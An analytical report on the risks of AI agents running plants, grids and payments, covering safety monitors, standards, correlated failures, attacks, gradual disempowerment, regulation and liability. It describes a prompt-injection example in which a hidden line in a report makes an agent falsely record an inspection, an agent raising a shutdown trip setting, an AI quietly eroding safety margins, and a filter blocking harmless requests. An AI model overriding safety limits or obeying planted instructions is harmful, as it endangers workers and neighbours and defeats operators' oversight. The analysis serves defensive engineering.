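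Sometimes the controller prevents an accident that something else started. If a pump fails, for example, the controller might cut the feed before the reactor overheats. Engineers can count this as protection, but the IEC limits the risk reduction they can claim to a factor of less than ten, which means assuming that the controller would fail to help in more than one case in ten. To claim more, they would have to build the controller to the standard for safety systems. They also have to consider whether part of the controller could have caused the problem.

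A spare copy of the controller does not solve this. Plants often keep a hot standby, a second controller that takes over if the first one breaks, but Kenexis warns that this is not redundancy. The same would apply to a second copy of a language model, which would keep the plant running if one server failed but would tend to misread a situation in the same way as the first.

### A simple controller that can take over

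Shutting down a reactor is expensive, so engineers would rather catch the AI's mistakes earlier. The best-known design for this is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. Sha (2001) summed up the idea behind it as using simplicity to control complexity. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three parts:

- A high-performance controller runs the process, without any guarantee that it is safe.
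- A safe controller does little except keep the process out of danger.
- A monitor decides which of the two is in charge.

The second controller can be less capable than the first. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its second controller performs a single preset manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and pulling it up.

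For a reactor, the monitor has to find the last moment at which the safe controller could still rescue the process:

highest possible temperature = temperature now + rise before the next check + rise after the takeover

Suppose an AI runs a reactor that has to stay below 207°C, and the monitor checks it every ten seconds. The safe controller can do only two things, close the feed and open the cooling valve fully. The design then works like this:

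1. The AI proposes new settings for the feed and the cooling.
2. The monitor works out how fast the temperature could rise before the next check if the AI made the worst possible choice. Here the answer is 0.3°C a second, or 3°C in ten seconds.
3. It adds the rise after a takeover. Material already in the reactor keeps reacting, so the temperature would go on climbing for a minute at a steadily falling rate, which adds up to 9°C.
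4. The monitor therefore needs a margin of 12°C, and lets the AI keep control as long as the reactor is no hotter than 195°C.
5. At one check the temperature is 196°C. Waiting could take the reactor to 208°C, so the monitor hands control to the safe controller. The temperature peaks at 205°C or lower and then falls.

A monitor that waited until 206°C would have switched too late, because the reactor could have reached 215°C. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) has the monitor switch earlier, when the plant could leave its safe region within the next update period. In this reactor, if the monitor failed, a separate safety system with its own sensor would still shut everything down at 207°C.

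*Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (2025) simulates a reactor with a temperature limit of 480 K (207°C). A learned controller that began training from a poor starting point exceeded that limit in three of ten test runs. No plant would install such a controller by itself, but with a good monitor in place, the same mistakes would mostly reduce production.

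Before anyone uses the design, engineers prove that the safe controller can keep the reactor below its limit from any condition in which it might take over. They can prove this for a device that moves two valves, though they could never do so for a language model. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace the proof when even the backup is too complicated to prove safe in advance. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks that sometimes issued unsafe commands still kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding.

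*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) extends Simplex to foundation models, which are general-purpose models such as language models. It recommends letting these models propose actions but never giving them unconstrained authority over anything critical to safety. The fault-handling agents tested on a simulated reactor had a similar arrangement, with a fixed fallback if they ran out of attempts.

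CISA and its partner agencies also advise plants to ensure that any process run by AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control. Manual control is the weaker fallback if operators are out of practice.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out a drawback of Simplex in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. In the original design, once the safe controller takes over, it never gives control back. Their version can return control to the AI and retrain it after a mistake. A plant might prefer to have an engineer find out what went wrong first, although the reactor would produce nothing in the meantime.

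Monitors can also interrupt an AI that is doing nothing wrong. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that this happens because many monitors judge a plan by whether the backup controller could recover from it. A skilled AI might be able to hold the reactor at 198°C for hours, but the monitor would stop it because the backup could not be guaranteed to bring the reactor back to safety from there. A weak backup therefore limits the benefit of using a more skilled AI.

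A working monitor reduces the number of demands on the safety system, perhaps from one a year to one every ten years. But if the monitor runs on the plant's ordinary control equipment, IEC 61511 limits the improvement engineers can claim to slightly less than tenfold, however well the monitor performs.

### What do the standards for AI require?

The most detailed international guidance on AI in safety functions is ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It notes that mature safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. As a technical report, it offers guidance but imposes no requirements, according to the certification company Nemko.

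TR 5469 suggests classifying AI by how close it is to the safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A | It is part of the safety function while the plant is running. |
| B | Engineers use it only to develop the safety function. |
| C | It is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. |
| D | It is outside the safety function, and strict separation keeps it from having any effect. |

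TR 5469 also suggests three classes of technology. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I, but Class II needs extra methods as well. For Class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough. According to TR 5469, deep-learning models will probably fall mostly into Class II or III. A language model that accepts any text as input looks like a candidate for Class III.

TR 5469's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. An AI that runs a reactor does this, so it belongs at level C rather than level D, even though it has no part in the shutdown system. Existing standards allow plants to use AI of any class at level D, even if it keeps learning while it works, but TR 5469 identifies no adequate methods for Class III AI at level C.

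This weakens the claim that it doesn't matter what the controller is like if a plant has good safety equipment. But the classification is only a suggestion. Engineers could address much of the concern by designing the shutdown system for the worst case, in which the AI constantly causes demands on it.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, will set requirements as well as give guidance. Its first part will cover conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Koelemij recommends this arrangement. Part three, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, will contain worked examples. Voting on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

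### Slow damage inside the limits

A monitor that checks only temperature will not detect harm that builds up at permitted temperatures. Suppose the reactor's lining lasts 20 years at 170°C and wears twice as fast for every 10°C above that. An AI that runs the reactor at 190°C to make more product would wear out the lining in five years without triggering the monitor. If the plant inspects the lining every eight years, the reactor could leak before the next inspection.

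Koelemij warns of the same pattern across a whole plant. An AI could move set points little by little, postpone maintenance and lower the priority of alarms. Each step would look reasonable, but together they would reduce the plant's margin of safety. He mainly worries about an attacker manipulating the AI, but an AI with a badly chosen goal could do the same without an attacker. His warning is an engineer's judgement, not a finding from accident statistics.

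Plants can reduce this kind of harm by setting limits on totals and trends as well as on single readings. The plant could cap the hours the reactor spends above 180°C each year, just as a bank can cap an agent's total daily payments. But a limit like this depends on somebody foreseeing the damage to the lining. Inspections are a better defence against damage that nobody predicted, as long as the AI does not schedule them.

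### Limits in the wrong place

The design of the switching logic is the key challenge in a Simplex system, according to *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022). In the reactor, the 12°C margin depends on the temperature levelling off within a minute of a takeover. With deposits on the cooling surface, that might take two minutes, and the temperature would rise by 18°C instead of 9°C. A takeover at 196°C would then end at 214°C unless the separate safety system intervened at 207°C. The engineers' proof would not cover this case because it assumes a clean reactor.

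A wider margin would allow for the deposits but reduce output. The text adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards points out that simple limits can restrict an AI so much that it behaves like the limiter, leaving no reason to use the AI. It also explains why checking each command separately is not enough. A reactor responds slowly to its valves, so a setting that is harmless at 170°C may be dangerous at 194°C, and the limit has to depend on the state of the whole process.

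Engineers can find some wrong limits by testing the safety system's takeover on the real plant at a lower temperature and comparing the temperature rise with the prediction. They would need to repeat the test as the equipment ages.

### Shared sensors and networks

Multiplying the failure probabilities of safety layers assumes that the layers fail independently. If a shutdown system and a relief valve each fail once in 100 demands, and do so independently, they fail together once in 10,000 demands. But if a tenth of each one's failures come from a cause that disables both, they fail together about once in 925 demands, almost eleven times as often.

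A common-cause failure disables several protections at once, as when a stuck gauge kept three alarms from sounding at Buncefield. The IEC asks engineers to consider whether the material that plugs a relief valve could also plug the safety system's sensors. It generally prohibits the controller and the safety system from sharing a sensor if that sensor's failure would create a situation in which the safety system must act, because the same failure may leave the safety system unable to do so. Engineers can make an exception if their analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

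AI gives plants a new reason to share equipment between control and safety systems, since a model that can read every sensor will usually make better decisions. Reading a safety sensor through a one-way connection does little harm. It is more dangerous if the AI can also write to the safety system, or to the computer that engineers use to program it. An agent trying only to stop a nuisance shutdown could then raise the trip setting to 220°C. IEC 61511 calls for enough independence that access to the ordinary control software cannot cause a dangerous failure of the safety functions.

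### When there is no safe place to stop

Most shutdown systems rely on the process being safe once it has stopped. IEC 61511 requires engineers to define a safe state for each safety function, and to look for states that are safe separately but dangerous together. For example, a chemical vessel may relieve its pressure by sending gas to a flare, a tall burner with limited capacity. If an AI runs ten vessels and one mistake shuts them all down at once, they could send the flare more gas than it can handle, even though every safety system worked.

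A power grid is harder still to shut down safely, because it has to match supply to demand every second. Disconnecting a generator protects it but shifts its load to the others. Shutting down the whole grid would cut power to hospitals and water pumps. Trading is much easier to halt, since a market can close for the night.

A grid's fallback therefore has to keep the grid running. According to *SAFTER* (2026), a backup controller must stay safe throughout the takeover and end in a state where it can remain safe. A grid's backup could combine conventional control software with automatic equipment that disconnects some customers to keep the power on for the rest. Both are far more complicated than a device that moves two valves, so they are harder to prove safe, and the operator has to pay to maintain them alongside the AI.

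The fallback also limits what the AI can save. Suppose conventional control needs 3 gigawatts of spare generating capacity to cope with a sudden failure, while an AI that predicts demand better needs only 1. If the operator cuts the reserve to 1 gigawatt and the AI then fails, conventional control takes over a grid it cannot keep stable. Keeping the full 3 gigawatts ready would make the handover safe but give up the saving.

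## What happens when many operators depend on the same models, or someone attacks them?

A power grid usually has enough reserve to cover the loss of a plant or two, but not of every plant at once. If all the plants run on the same AI model, one fault in the model could shut them all down together.

### Ten plants with one fault

Suppose a region has ten power plants and each fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on a given day is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion. If every failure comes from a fault that the plants share, all ten fail together on 1% of days.

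Most real cases fall in between. In the table, the region has enough power without two of its plants but runs short if it loses three or more.

| Cause of the failures | Days a year with at least one plant down | How often three or more fail on the same day |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 35 | Once in 24 years |
| One in ten from a shared fault | 32 | Once in 2.5 years |
| All from a shared fault | 3.7 | 3.7 days a year |

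Each plant fails equally often in all three rows, so a manager who looks only at one plant's record can't tell which row describes the region. The manager also has little reason to care, because if one AI model is slightly more reliable than the rest, each plant does better by choosing it, and most of the harm when all ten fail falls on the people who lose power.

### A measured case of a shared fault

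On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft put the number at 8.5 million (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever*). That was less than 1% of all Windows devices, but many of them belonged to organisations that other people rely on. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* found signs of downtime at 759 US hospitals, affecting nearly 1,100 services. More than half of those services were non-clinical or couldn't be classified, so the count doesn't show how many patients the outage affected.

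CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault:

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a feature whose definition listed 21 inputs, although the code supplied only 20.
2. The tests missed the mismatch because they accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to read it.
3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a configuration file that did require the 21st input. An automatic checker approved the file because it also assumed that there were 21.
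4. Customers' computers tried to read the missing input and crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. But this did not restart the computers that had already crashed, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of the company's Windows customers' machines to be back online.

The file was configuration data, separate from the AI models in CrowdStrike's product. But the same thing could happen to an AI controller if its supplier updates every customer at once. CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages, starting with a small group of machines, and lets customers choose when to install them. If it had first sent the file to 1% of the machines that crashed, it could have stopped after 85,000 crashed.

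Staged releases work well for faults that appear within minutes. They would offer little protection if an updated model misread an alarm that goes off only in a hard frost, because the update would reach every operator long before winter.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Operators could reduce the shared risk by using models from different developers, provided those models fail in different ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong.

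When two models both answered a question incorrectly, they often chose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

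Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys, since two good models can both give the right answer and both be marked wrong. The models date from early 2025 or before. If the pattern has continued, today's models make fewer mistakes but share more of them.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. It compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation was 0.77, where 0 means errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together. The typical range for people is 0.1 to 0.3, but that figure comes from earlier research on other questions. The models' errors can also correlate without a shared flaw, because an event that surprises everybody makes all the forecasts wrong in the same direction.

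Having one model check another is less useful when both make the same mistakes. Suppose a payments agent makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 payments, and a second model misses 1% of them. About one gets through. If the second model misses 30 of the 100 because it would make the same mistakes itself, and 1% of the rest, about 31 get through. A company might not discover this in testing if it used a third model to mark the results. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrate less accurate models, because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given it themselves.

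### How many suppliers are there?

Thousands of language models are available, but only a few companies make the most capable ones. OpenAI made the two best performers in Andon Labs' vending-machine test of September 2026. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) judges that seven large US technology companies and a handful of others control leading AI research, with a parallel effort in China, but he gives no market shares.

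Buying from several companies does not always spread the risk. Anthropic's Fable 5 model is available through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A firm could sign contracts with all three and still depend on one model. A firm that buys models from two developers could also lose both if the models run on the same cloud service and that service fails.

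### When a supplier switches a model off

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company would disable both models for every customer because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

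The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

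An operator using Fable 5 would have lost it for more than 18 days, whichever side was right. Pitts allows a fleet of driverless trucks 53 minutes of network failure a year, and this outage was almost 500 times as long. The harm to critical operations was probably small, because the model was only three days old and Anthropic's other models kept working. The same order would do much more damage if it covered a model that hundreds of plants had used for a year.

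Fable 5 also returned with a new filter, added by Anthropic, that blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. A plant that used Fable 5 to maintain its control programs would have received some answers from a model it had not tested for that job. Users see a notice when this happens, but an unattended agent might not act on it.

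Nationality also affected access. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners at the end of the month.

Suppliers also withdraw models for ordinary commercial reasons. If each model stays on sale for two years, a plant that keeps its equipment for 10 to 15 years will need to test and use five to eight models. The plant also can't be sure that a planned model will be released. For example, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its expected release.

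An operator can protect itself by keeping a second model tested and ready, or by running a published model on its own computers, where no supplier can switch it off. An operator that runs its own copy is responsible for maintaining and securing it. A contract that promises a year's notice would help if a supplier withdrew a model for commercial reasons, but not if a government ordered it to do so immediately.

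### New routes for attackers

Accident rates are weak evidence about the risk of attack, because an attacker looks for the rare conditions in which a system fails and then creates them. Giving an AI control of equipment also creates more opportunities for attack. The AI needs connections to receive readings from the plant and send commands back, and an attacker may be able to use them too. Someone who takes over an agent's account gains all its permissions, which may cover email, payments and plant software.

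Language models have a weakness that conventional controllers don't. A model receives both its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it can mistake one for the other. In an attack known as prompt injection, attackers exploit this by hiding instructions in the material. For example, a contractor's report might contain a line, invisible to a human reader, that tells a maintenance agent to record a pump as inspected. A false temperature reading can fool a conventional controller, but it can't give the controller a new task.

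Developers train models to ignore such instructions, but an attacker can keep trying. If a model resists 99% of malicious messages and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, a related attack in which users persuade a model to bypass its safeguards. A message that works on one plant's agent may also work at every other plant that uses the same model, so an attacker could make many plants fail at once, which would almost never happen by chance.

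The most dependable defences are limits enforced outside the agent, such as a bank's list of approved accounts or a read-only connection to the safety system, because they work even if the agent obeys a hidden instruction. A deceived agent can still misuse the permissions it has, for example by recording an inspection that never happened.

AI can also help attackers. In a laboratory test reported in October 2026, AI models achieved all eight attack goals that the consultancy Booz Allen had set on a replica of a factory's systems, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*. People approved each physical action during the test.

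Attackers are already causing physical damage. Help Net Security reports that in six months they disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and put a British gas-turbine plant out of action for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI. The attacks show that attackers can reach such equipment, but not whether AI control would make it easier to attack.

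Leo Simonovich, who runs the industrial security business at Siemens Energy, argues in POWER that AI can find and exploit a weakness within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover an attack and recover. His company sells protection against such attacks. He wants operators to install security updates faster and more often, but a plant that installs a faulty update immediately may be among the first to crash, as computers did in the CrowdStrike outage. If the plant waits a month to see whether the update is safe, the old weakness stays open for that month. Plants can ease this conflict by separating their networks, so that fewer machines need urgent updates.

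### Accidents that nobody foresaw

Some accidents happen without an attacker or a faulty update. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that certain systems will have serious accidents from time to time, however carefully people design and run them.

One of his main examples was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had been sent the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

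Perrow's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Small failures happen all the time in any large system.
2. In a complex system, the parts affect each other in ways that designers did not expect and operators can't see. Small failures can therefore combine into a problem that nobody has prepared for.
3. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly triggers the next and there is little slack, so the problem spreads before anyone understands it.
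4. Extra safety devices deal with the failures that engineers foresee, but they also add parts and connections, which allow new combinations.
5. Complexity calls for people on the spot who are free to improvise. Tight coupling calls for strict central rules, so that everybody reacts quickly and in the same way. An organisation can't fully do both.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied by studying organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents. They found that crews on US aircraft carriers followed rank in routine work, but when flying became intense, authority moved to whoever knew most. Even junior sailors could stop a landing. This is evidence against Perrow's last step, because the crews combined strict rules with freedom to act. They also trained constantly, studied their near misses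 and had more people than routine work required.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found a series of dangerous near misses and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. But no weapon had gone off by accident, which seemed to favour the Berkeley researchers. The dispute is hard to settle because decades without a disaster could reflect either good management or luck.

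Language-model agents could make a plant both more complex and more tightly coupled. They can connect systems that engineers used to keep apart, such as purchasing and production, and act on one within seconds of a change in the other. AI might also reduce the danger, since a program that reads every sensor could detect an unusual combination of readings before a human operator does.

The Berkeley findings are less encouraging for a company that adopts AI to cut its wage bill. The safe organisations relied on spare staff and constant practice, which look like waste in any year without an emergency. Perrow's ideas also suggest adding slack, which is a cheaper precaution. For example, a storage tank between two stages of production gives people time to understand a failure before it spreads.

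### Could people lose control of the economy gradually?

Competition discourages that kind of slack. If one refinery saves $2 million a year by dismissing the ten operators who can run it by hand, its rivals have a reason to do the same. Once they all have, they may find nobody left to hire when they want manual operators again.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, extend this kind of reasoning to the whole of society. They call the result gradual disempowerment, and it doesn't require any AI system to seize power. In outline:

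1. Firms replace workers, and later managers, because competitors that use AI have lower costs.
2. Firms and governments then depend less on people. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy and content.
3. People can still vote and choose what to buy. But these powers weaken as their incomes shrink and as AI produces more of the culture and advice that shape their choices.
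4. Losses in one area speed up losses in others. For example, people with less economic power find it harder to influence the laws that decide who owns the AI.
5. Any country that tries to reverse the process falls behind those that don't, so eventually nobody can.

Two theoretical papers explore whether institutions could stop this. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a possible "Hollow Economy", in which measured output grows enormously while human control disappears. In its model, firms gradually come to have people set goals, machines do the work, and a shrinking group of overstretched people answer for the results. This is avoidable if people can practise their skills in simulations, share ways of checking AI's work and make firms pay for the risks they create.

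*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about relying on law. In its model, legal protections last only while the penalty for breaking them is large compared with what an AI can produce. As AI becomes more productive, the same penalty deters it less. If another AI enforces the law, people's safety depends on whether that AI cares about them. Both papers base their conclusions on assumptions rather than observations of real economies.

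Jedlička objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave out serious resistance, and that they include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process down. He expects people to organise against AI, perhaps well before the most advanced systems arrive, and countries to take different paths. This is a good reason to doubt that the process would be smooth, but resistance doesn't always succeed. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, so workers would have more leverage early in the process, before AI can replace them.

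According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most convincing accounts of such disempowerment either require AI systems that don't do what their owners want, or leave some people in charge. If an AI faithfully serves a company's shareholders, for instance, the shareholders still hold power even if everyone else has lost it. On this view, the danger is the familiar one of a few people holding too much power.

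*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* defends the original argument on the grounds that people might fail to cooperate even if everyone had a loyal AI representative. Countries in an arms race could each have an excellent AI negotiator and still not reach an agreement, because more skilful negotiators also find cleverer ways to make threats and commitments. The writer is not certain, and says it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter.

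In a comment on Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Matthew Barnett, a founder of Mechanize, suggests that a peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. He points out that the aristocracy lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution, and that few people now regret it. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, who needed the same food, clean air and safe cities as they did, whereas an economy run by and for machines might not depend on any of these.

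## What do regulators allow, and who answers for the damage?

Competition can push companies to adopt AI control before it is safe, and regulation is the usual restraint. Neither the EU nor the US has a general ban on letting AI run a plant or a trading desk. Mines and financial markets have rules for automated control, most of them written before language-model agents existed. Plants that want to use such agents have mainly voluntary guidance to follow.

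### Advice that plants may ignore

The most specific advice is the guidance that CISA and agencies from six other countries issued in December 2025. Three of its recommendations bear directly on control:

- Language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".
- Companies should limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly because AI may respond too slowly.
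- Any process that AI runs needs a fallback to conventional automation or manual operation. Companies should decide in advance how badly the AI has to perform before the fallback takes over.

"Limit" is weaker than "forbid", so a learned controller like the one at ENEOS could fit this advice. The agencies also tell companies to check first whether an established technology would do the job. They suggest contracts that let the operator switch off AI features and require the supplier to disclose any sign that the AI can give bad advice or act inappropriately.

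All of this is voluntary, and a company does not break the law merely by ignoring it.

Later guidance is stricter about agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), written jointly by agencies from five countries, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also recommends that people approve high-impact actions in advance, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions those are. It deals with office IT, so the December document is still the main guidance for plant equipment.

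Many operators would struggle to provide the manual fallback. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, describes a SANS survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. The figure comes through an industry coalition that wants more money for security, but even a much higher share would be worrying, because Fable 5 was unavailable for over 18 days in June 2026.

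An attacker could also cause such an outage by using up a company's token allowance. The agencies call this a denial-of-tokens attack, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance*. This risk is another reason to keep a fallback that doesn't need AI.

### What the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act is binding, and its strictest rules for permitted uses apply to AI it classes as high-risk. This includes AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) explain in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that these are components whose failure could endanger people or property and seriously disrupt the service.

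The Act does not ban full automation of these services. It requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to manage its risks, test it and document how it works. For critical infrastructure, the provider can do the required assessment without an outside inspector. If the system causes a serious and irreversible disruption, the provider has to report it within two days. A company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

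The Act also requires human oversight. Providers must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. Where relevant, they must build in constraints that the system cannot override. The company using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a company could appoint a qualified supervisor who still misses most of them.

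The list of services leaves out mines, refineries and most chemical plants, as well as trading and company payments. AI in a refinery can still count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law covers, such as a pressure vessel, and that law requires an outside assessment of the product.

The scope of "safety component" is also unclear. The Act's examples include systems that protect a water network by monitoring its pressure. An AI that decides when to run the pumps might not qualify, although its mistakes could cut off a town's water. Ahmadi and Haas (2026) advise manufacturers to decide early whether a function only assists or is safety-critical control. The European Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026, but according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, they are not binding and have no timetable for adoption.

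Companies have been given more time to comply. The high-risk rules were due on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier, on 27 July, as Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include those in critical infrastructure.
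- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI inside products that EU safety law covers.

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A water company that installs a controller in November 2027 and doesn't modify it may never have to comply with the rules. An agent whose supplier keeps replacing its language model would probably lose the exemption sooner.

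### Machines that learn

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 to new machines sold in the EU. It requires an outside body to assess a machine if a safety function, such as stopping when a person comes near, relies on machine learning that can change its own behaviour. Using AI only to make a machine faster does not trigger this requirement.

The regulation also bars autonomous machines from acting beyond their defined task and movement space, a restriction similar to the permission line of a driverless truck. An autonomous vehicle must have a supervisory function that lets a person stop it remotely, and it must not operate while that function is inactive.

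SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* lists machinery as a special case, so manufacturers can't be sure that the August 2028 date applies to AI in machines.

### How mines and markets got their rules

Western Australia published a code of practice for autonomous mining in 2015, seven years after driverless trucks started work. Under the code, a mine operator should assess the risks, separate people from the machines and introduce the equipment in stages. Once the trucks are running, the operator should control who enters their area, manage changes to roads and software, and keep staff trained. Departing from a code like this is not an offence in itself, but a court can treat the code as evidence of what a careful operator would have done.

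US regulators adopted SEC Rule 15c3-5 six months after the flash crash of May 2010. It requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to automatically block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. The broker must control these checks itself and review them every year, and its chief executive must certify them. The rule applies whether a person, a fixed formula or a language model produced the order.

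The SEC's market access rule already required brokers to have limits on their orders when Knight Capital's software failed in 2012, but Knight had not connected its limits to its router. The SEC fined Knight $12 million the following year, in its first case under the rule.

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms, requires firms that trade by algorithm to test their systems, set trading limits and notify both their regulator and the exchange (Article 17). More detailed rules require a kill switch, a yearly stress test at twice the peak message traffic of the previous six months, and alerts within five seconds of a problem. Knight's unwanted positions would have grown by about $12 million in those five seconds, so the automatic limits matter more than the alert.

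| Rule | Before operation | During operation | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia's mining code | Assess risks, separate people and machines, test in stages | Control access, manage changes, keep staff trained | Evidence in court |
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Set credit and capital limits | Block orders automatically, review controls yearly | Binding |
| MiFID II, Article 17 | Test algorithms, notify regulator and exchange | Enforce limits, monitor trading, keep a kill switch | Binding |
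| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Manage risks, document and assess the system | Human oversight, records, incident reports | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| CISA and partners' guidance | Test away from the live plant | Human in the loop, fallback without AI | Voluntary |

The trading rules limit what the machine can do and leave the firm to judge the quality of its algorithm. Regulators can apply these rules to a language-model agent without a new law. This approach is harder to extend to an agent with many different tools, because nobody has agreed on a list of the limits it needs.

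Finance also has newer, voluntary guidance on AI. Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* describes 230 controls that a partnership led by the US Treasury produced in February 2026.

The US federal process-safety rule requires chemical plants that handle large amounts of dangerous substances to assess the effects of a change in technology before they make it. Putting an AI agent in charge of a reactor would be such a change, but the rule does not specify how reliable the agent has to be.

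### Who pays when a vessel bursts?

A hypothetical accident shows how the law might divide the cost. A chemical plant in the EU uses an agent built by an integrator, a company that connects systems from different suppliers. The agent runs on another company's language model. As in the earlier example, the model outputs a made-up pressure limit for a vessel whose data sheet is missing. The integrator copies the limit into the automatic check, and the plant's operator accepts the system without confirming the limit. The agent later raises the pressure above what the vessel can take. Because the operator skipped an inspection, deposits have blocked the relief valve. It fails to open, and the vessel bursts.

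| Loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| The plant and its lost production | €40 million |
| Injured workers | €5 million |
| Neighbours' injuries and homes | €35 million |
| Neighbouring businesses' buildings and lost sales | €20 million |

**The operator** is the obvious first party to sue. It chose the system and skipped the inspection, and it can't defend itself by saying that the agent made the decision. In some countries, including Germany, neighbours of certain hazardous plants can claim damages without proving negligence.

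Equipment suppliers can contribute to a disaster and pay almost none of the cost. At Buncefield, a gauge and an independent switch both failed, and a tank overflowed. The High Court in London held the oil company Total liable for the negligence that let this happen, and Total faced claims of hundreds of millions of pounds. In the criminal case, a court fined Total £3.6 million and the companies that made and installed the switch £1,000 each.

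**The integrator** put the false limit into the check, so the operator could sue it for breach of contract. Software and engineering contracts often cap such claims. If the cap is the integrator's €2 million fee, the operator can recover at most 5% of its own €40 million loss, unless the cap is legally unenforceable.

The neighbours have no contract with the integrator, so the cap doesn't bind them. They can use the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. They have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their loss, but not that anyone was careless. If the technology makes either excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the neighbours show that it is likely.

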